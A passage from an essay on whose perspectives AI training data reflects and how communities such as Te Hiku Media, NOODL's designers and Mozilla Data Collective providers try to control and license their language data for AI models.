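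Fricker would agree with much of this. She denies that credibility is something to share out fairly, like wealth or health care, because a hearer's duty is simply to match it to the evidence. The objection also applies to Sorensen and colleagues' definitions, which treat an answer as correct if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it, even though overwhelming majorities have been wrong before.

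The objection therefore holds against using population shares to settle facts or treating a view as reasonable only because it is popular. Stranisci and colleagues' audit includes a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as part of a voter drive. An annotator objected that removing it would lose a political viewpoint. A model shouldn't repeat the accusation as fact, but it may need such text in its training data to recognize the claim and answer someone who believes it.

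Developers who aim for truth rather than demographic balance still have to consider who wrote the data, because otherwise it will simply reflect who happens to publish. Sometimes a neglected group also has the evidence. Kay and colleagues give the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents complained of foul, discoloured tap water after the city switched to a polluted river. Officials dismissed them until academics found alarming levels of lead. A model trained only on the officials' statements would have learned something false.

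Some questions, such as how much adults owe their parents, may have no settled answer for a model to follow. The objection also doesn't bear on whether models serve Khmer speakers well. Nor does it bear on whether a developer may use a community's songs without asking, since whether a text is true doesn't determine who owns it.

### Can users ask for the view they want?

Another objection is that a model's default view hardly matters, because users can tell the model which perspective to take. A Muslim student, for example, can ask for an Islamic argument about interest on loans. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives this objection some support, reporting that pretrained models already contain knowledge of how values differ, which developers can draw out by giving a model a persona.

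Letting users steer the model works well for traditions that have written a great deal about their own views, as Islamic jurists have about interest. It also means the developer doesn't have to choose one default for everyone. For a user who knows what to ask for, steering is probably better than any fixed mixture of training text.

Instructing a model to represent a group works much less well if the model knows little about that group. An instruction can't supply knowledge the model never learned, and it can produce a caricature, such as the exaggeratedly disapproving Russian in Durmus and colleagues' study. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that a change in a model's answer doesn't show that the new answer represents the group faithfully.

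Many users will also never ask. Few artists on Squarespace used its one-click opt-out, and a chatbot's users may not realize that its answer reflects one view among several. The people a model describes often aren't the ones using it. If a landlord asks a chatbot about Roma tenants, a Roma family cannot steer the answer.

A user also can't request a perspective without some idea that it exists. Before women had a name for sexual harassment, someone troubled by her boss's behaviour wouldn't have known what to ask for. And steering does nothing for a community that wanted to stay out of the training data, because a model can imitate its members well only if it has learned from their writing.

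## How communities try to control their own language data

Some communities want good models in their own language but don't want outside companies to use their language data without asking. They collect the recordings and texts themselves and set conditions on who may use them. Advocates call this data sovereignty, a community's claim to decide how people collect and use data it made or that describe it.

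### Knowledge that no single person wrote

Copyright protects a particular text or recording, usually belongs to whoever made it, and eventually expires. Suppose a woman tells a linguist a story that she learned from her grandmother. Nobody alive wrote the story, so copyright probably doesn't cover it. Copyright does cover the recording, which the linguist or a university will often own. The owner could then license it to an AI developer, and the woman's community might have no legal way to object.

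Many communities don't believe one person can own knowledge. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, a Māori speaker named Shedlock calls individual ownership of data "a very Pākehā" idea (Pākehā are New Zealanders of European descent). He explains that many people hold the knowledge about a family or tribe at any one time.

Creative Commons, the organization behind the best-known open licences, now accepts part of this argument. *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Data* (Harris, 2026) introduces the organization's advice to museums, libraries and archives. According to this advice, a work's copyright status doesn't settle who may use it, and institutions may have good reasons not to digitize Indigenous material or share it openly. They should consult the community first. Communities can also attach labels to digitized items, for example to ask for attribution or non-commercial use,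 but a crawler that copies only the text of a page may well omit them.

### What the CARE principles would require

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and advocates, published four principles for Indigenous data, known by their initials as CARE. They complement the older FAIR principles, which aim to make data easier to use by making it findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE concerns who decides how data is used and who benefits from it. Because CARE covers Indigenous data of every kind, the last column of the table is an interpretation of what the principles would mean for a model developer.

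| Principle | Meaning | What a model developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples gain from the use of their data | Build a model that works well in their language at a price they can afford, or pay for their own projects |
| Authority to control | They govern how others use the data | Get permission before training, and ask again before using the data in another model |
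| Responsibility | Users of the data account for what they do and help the community build its own skills | Report which models used the data, and train and employ speakers |
| Ethics | The people's rights and wellbeing come first, now and in future uses | Let the community assess risks, such as surveillance, before release |

A company could satisfy the first principle without the second. If it scraped every Māori web page and built an excellent free translator, Māori speakers would benefit but would have had no control over their data. The second principle is the hardest to follow for a developer that relies on Common Crawl, because the developer rarely knows who wrote a page and so can't ask them for permission. Even a developer with permission may lose track of the data if another company trains on the output of the developer's model.

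### Te Hiku Media

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is at Te Hiku Media, an organization that dates from 1990 and is based in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. It is part of the country's network of tribal radio stations. According to RNZ, the national public broadcaster, it is a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes.

By 2017 Te Hiku had digitized thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. The Spinoff gives a lower figure, about 1,000 hours of Māori speakers, perhaps because it leaves out music and other material. Transcribing the recordings by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, to automate it.

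Speech recognition software usually learns from recordings matched with accurate transcripts, but most of the archive had no such transcripts. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku ran a competition in 2018 to gather new recordings of people speaking Māori. The models use only material that people contributed with full consent, and contributors keep ownership. People recorded in the 1990s can't have had speech recognition in mind, so they or their families presumably consented later to this use of the older recordings.

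The first result was Kaituhi, an automatic transcription tool. Te Hiku then made a synthetic Māori voice, a pronunciation app called Rongo and an interface called Papa Reo that lets other software use Te Hiku's speech tools. A government science fund is supporting the Papa Reo project for seven years from 2020.

Te Hiku wrote its own licences for these tools. It calls them kaitiakitanga licences, from the Māori word for guardianship, and bases them on tikanga, or customary protocols. The Māori scholar Kukutai (2024) explains that the licence for Papa Reo bars its use for surveillance, for tracking people and for building collections of Māori text or speech. The rules for data depend on the tool:

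- People who upload recordings to Kaituhi remain the guardians of those recordings and decide who else in their organization can use them. Te Hiku Media forbids anyone to use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models.
- For speech that people share through Rongo, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian. It may train its own models on the speech, but only for purposes that fit its values and help the language.

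Rongo's terms, like those of many commercial apps, let Te Hiku train on what users say. But Te Hiku limits what the data can be used for, and five tribes own the organization.

Te Hiku Media rejects open licensing because it expects outsiders to benefit more than Māori would. In its licence for Papa Reo, it argues that colonization has held back Māori people's ability to develop technology, and that simply opening up its tools and data would let others colonize Māori again, this time digitally.

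Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that large technology companies tried to buy the rights to the speech data and that Te Hiku refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, now Te Hiku's chief executive, said of the companies that "they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

Refusing to sell did not keep the Māori language out of other companies' models. OpenAI's multilingual speech recognition model, Whisper, also handles Māori. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to Te Hiku's evaluation of Whisper, titled "another case study in Colonisation". Te Hiku can control its own archive, but companies can still train models on whatever Māori audio they find online.

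### An African licence with two sets of terms

Te Hiku decides who may use its data. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed for African language datasets, instead sets the conditions in advance, and they depend on the user's location.

As Tarkowski (2026) explains in *NOODL*, an ordinary open licence gives a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same rights to a dataset. The company already has the computers, staff and money to turn the data into a product, so it can launch one before any local developer is ready. That may leave no market for a local product.

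*The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, sets different terms for users in developing countries and users elsewhere. Users in developing countries can use, change and share the data for free. They can pass on modified versions only under the same licence and only within developing countries. Users elsewhere owe the dataset's creators royalties or some other benefit. Everyone must credit the contributors.

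Location is a crude measure of need. A wealthy bank in Lagos can use the data without giving anything back, while a small university in Portugal has to offer something in return. A multinational might also try to qualify for free use by opening an office in Nairobi. Because the free permission is irrevocable, a community that changes its mind can't withdraw it from users in developing countries who follow the terms.

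As of April 2026, the licence covered only one dataset, so there is little evidence of how it works in practice. Licences like this also keep data out of collections such as the Common Pile, which accepts only text that anyone may use for any purpose.

### Larger programmes in 2026

Mozilla Data Collective lets communities choose the conditions on which they share data, instead of requiring a single licence. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, launched the platform in November 2025. It grew out of Common Voice, whose volunteers donate recordings for anyone to use. Gillin (2026) reports in *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* that the rise of generative AI led some Common Voice communities to ask who really benefited. Some still wanted full openness, while others wanted more control or payment.

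On the new platform, data providers can share a dataset openly, limit it to research, restrict it to certain countries or charge for it. They can also review each request before releasing the data. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) reports that by May 2026, more than 190 organizations had shared over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages. The datasets include oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon, and Romansh newspapers from Switzerland.

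Paid datasets became available on Mozilla Data Collective on 30 July 2026. The provider receives the full price, and the buyer pays the platform an additional 5%. Paid listings are open to verified organizations, according to Pangeanic, a language technology company that sells data there. The money therefore goes to an organization, which may or may not pass any of it on to the people whose voices it recorded.

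The largest programme has less settled rules. On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Mozilla Data Collective and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. The coalition aims to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI in their own language and voice within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The partners plan to build shared data under open licences, measure progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty.

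Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that a secretariat will track each partner's commitments, but that the coalition is still working out its governance. Some partners already run large projects. Google is funding the collection of more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district of India, at least a hundred times The Spinoff's figure for Te Hiku's archive.

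Open licences and data sovereignty can conflict. If a community's recordings enter an open collection, any company can train on them, which is what Te Hiku and the designers of NOODL want to prevent. The commitment in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* may let communities avoid this conflict, because it calls only for "non-proprietary" data to be open to every developer, and a community might keep its own data outside that category. The commitment also promises local ownership and investment so that value flows back to communities, but it sets no rates of pay for speakers.

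The table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | Who holds the data | Who may train on them | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku, as guardian for contributors | Te Hiku; others only by agreement | Te Hiku doesn't sell the data; public grants have supported its work |
| NOODL | The dataset's creators | Users in developing countries freely; others in return for royalties or benefits | The dataset's creators |
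| Common Voice | Mozilla | Anyone | Nobody |
| Mozilla Data Collective | The provider, which can store them with Mozilla | Anyone the provider's licence allows | The provider, if it charges |
| Gates Foundation coalition | Not yet settled | Any developer, for the open part | Not yet settled |

Another partner, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), is working on what data a community should collect. In the summer of 2026 it published a framework for a "minimum viable dataset", meaning the least data a language needs for a given use. CODI's *Towards an equitable cultural and linguistic representation and participation* describes the plan for several tiers of dataset, each tied to a real use. A community that wants web search in its language needs much less data than one that wants a chatbot.

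CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* distinguishes translation from representation, so it covers cultural accuracy, ownership and consent as well as the amount of data. Members of the working group also planned to check the framework's technical model against the CARE principles, according to minutes CODI published. The framework is voluntary, and CODI has not yet turned it into a toolkit that communities can use.

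### Can a community enforce its licence?

A licence is easiest to enforce when the data never leave the community's computers. Te Hiku can cut off a customer who misuses Papa Reo, but once someone has downloaded a dataset, the community can only object to misuse after it happens.

Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025), in the November version, make the licence a contract between the provider and the downloader alone, so enforcing it falls to the provider. Mozilla may act against a downloader who breaks the licence but doesn't have to. Providers also agree to cover Mozilla's costs if a dispute with a downloader leads to a claim against Mozilla. A group of Mada speakers might therefore have to pay to sue a company on another continent.

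The contract also binds only people who accepted it. If a downloader reposts the recordings and a crawler collects them, the company that trains on them never agreed to the contract. The community would then have to rely on copyright, which may not cover its stories, and in the United States a developer could argue that its training was fair use.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of downloaders. If each of n downloaders independently has a probability p of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak is

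1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, the chance is about 10% for 10 downloaders and 63% for 100. Reviewing requests can lower both numbers, but it also means fewer developers use the data.

Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data is created, shared* (2025) lists watermarks and tags specific to each user among the platform's technical safeguards. The tags could help identify who leaked a copy, but they can't recover the copy. The platform's head told Entrepreneur UK that legal and technical safeguards don't eliminate the risk of bad actors.

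It is harder still to prove that a company trained on a leaked dataset. Chinese official wording is common online, yet commercial models completed few of the phrases researchers tested. A small archive would probably leave a much fainter trace. Removing the archive's influence from a model is even harder. In a talk that the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* summarizes, Mozilla Data Collective's speaker said individuals have no realistic way to remove their data from models.

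Community licences probably work best against companies that want to avoid legal trouble and bad publicity. Unlike a scraped web page, they also give such companies someone to negotiate with.

### Who speaks for a community?

New Zealand law recognizes the Māori language as a taonga, or treasure, that belongs to the Māori people. Te Hiku belongs to five iwi in one region, and there are many other iwi, some with their own dialects. Te Hiku bans using Kaituhi to build Māori datasets, and as worded, the ban applies to Māori developers from other regions as well as to foreign companies. Te Hiku could give those developers permission, but other Māori might ask why Te Hiku gets to decide. Its claim to decide is strong for its own archive, which it spent decades collecting, but weaker for the language as a whole.

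Omino distinguishes the language communities that keep a language alive from the "data communities" that build datasets, according to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*. A royalty to a dataset's creators may go to a university department and never reach the villages where its students made the recordings. Omino wants communities to own their data and decide what counts as a benefit, which is often something lasting for the whole community rather than cash. Deshni Govender, another speaker at the workshop, noted that extraction also happens within countries, so keeping data in Africa doesn't by itself protect minorities.

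A Carnegie Endowment study of language technology groups in Africa found that communities there have distinct and often conflicting interests. Licences don't resolve these conflicts. Mozilla Data Collective requires data providers to confirm that they have the necessary rights and consents, but nobody can show that every speaker of a language agrees. A platform can at least require providers to say who decided to share the data and how, and let groups that disagree publish datasets on different terms.

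### Do models improve?

There are few figures on whether community-held data lead to better models. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, reports that Te Hiku's speech recognition is 92% accurate and, citing *Time* magazine, that it outperforms similar attempts by large international companies. Researchers usually measure such systems by their word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N

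where S, D and I are the numbers of words the software gets wrong, leaves out and adds, and N is the number of words actually spoken. If the 92% refers to words, the system makes about 8 errors per 100. But Cleary doesn't describe the test recordings or give the rivals' scores. Clear studio speech is much easier to transcribe than an elder talking in a noisy kitchen, so the comparison means little without those details.

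In Malawi, a community project is training Whisper further on new recordings of Chichewa so that people can report emergencies by phone in their own language. The Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* reports that response times fell from 72 hours to 6. Much of that improvement may come from having a toll-free number and staff who act on the calls, so it doesn't show how much better Whisper became at recognizing spoken Chichewa.

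The best-controlled evidence is still the improvement in Norwegian models from training on the National Library's collection, but a library with a nearly complete archive is in a very different position from a volunteer group with a few hundred hours of speech.

### Does restriction make scarcity worse?

When little text or speech data exists for a language, restricting a dataset could make the general assistants that most people use worse at that language. Openness also helped the Malawi project, which could build on Whisper only because OpenAI had released the model.

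However, some data might not exist without restrictions on who can use it. Suppose speakers would record 100 hours of speech if anyone could use the recordings, and 300 hours if a local organization controlled access. With open access, twenty developers could each train on the 100 hours. If the organization gave access to only one developer, that developer could train on 300 hours and might build speakers a better transcription tool, but the other nineteen would have no data from this source.

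Whether community control brings in more contributions is unclear. Common Voice has attracted more than a million contributors and 36,000 hours of speech on fully open terms, so openness doesn't deter everyone. But that total covers about 300 languages, and people who distrust open licences are unlikely to have contributed. Tarkowski argues, plausibly, that open data can crowd out local developers, but doesn't measure this effect.

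A community can set different terms for different material. It could release ordinary conversations and news openly, so that general models learn the language, and keep family histories and ceremonial recordings under its own control. This would still give large companies some of the advantage that Te Hiku objects to, but the community would give up control only over the material that is most useful for training models and least likely to be sensitive.
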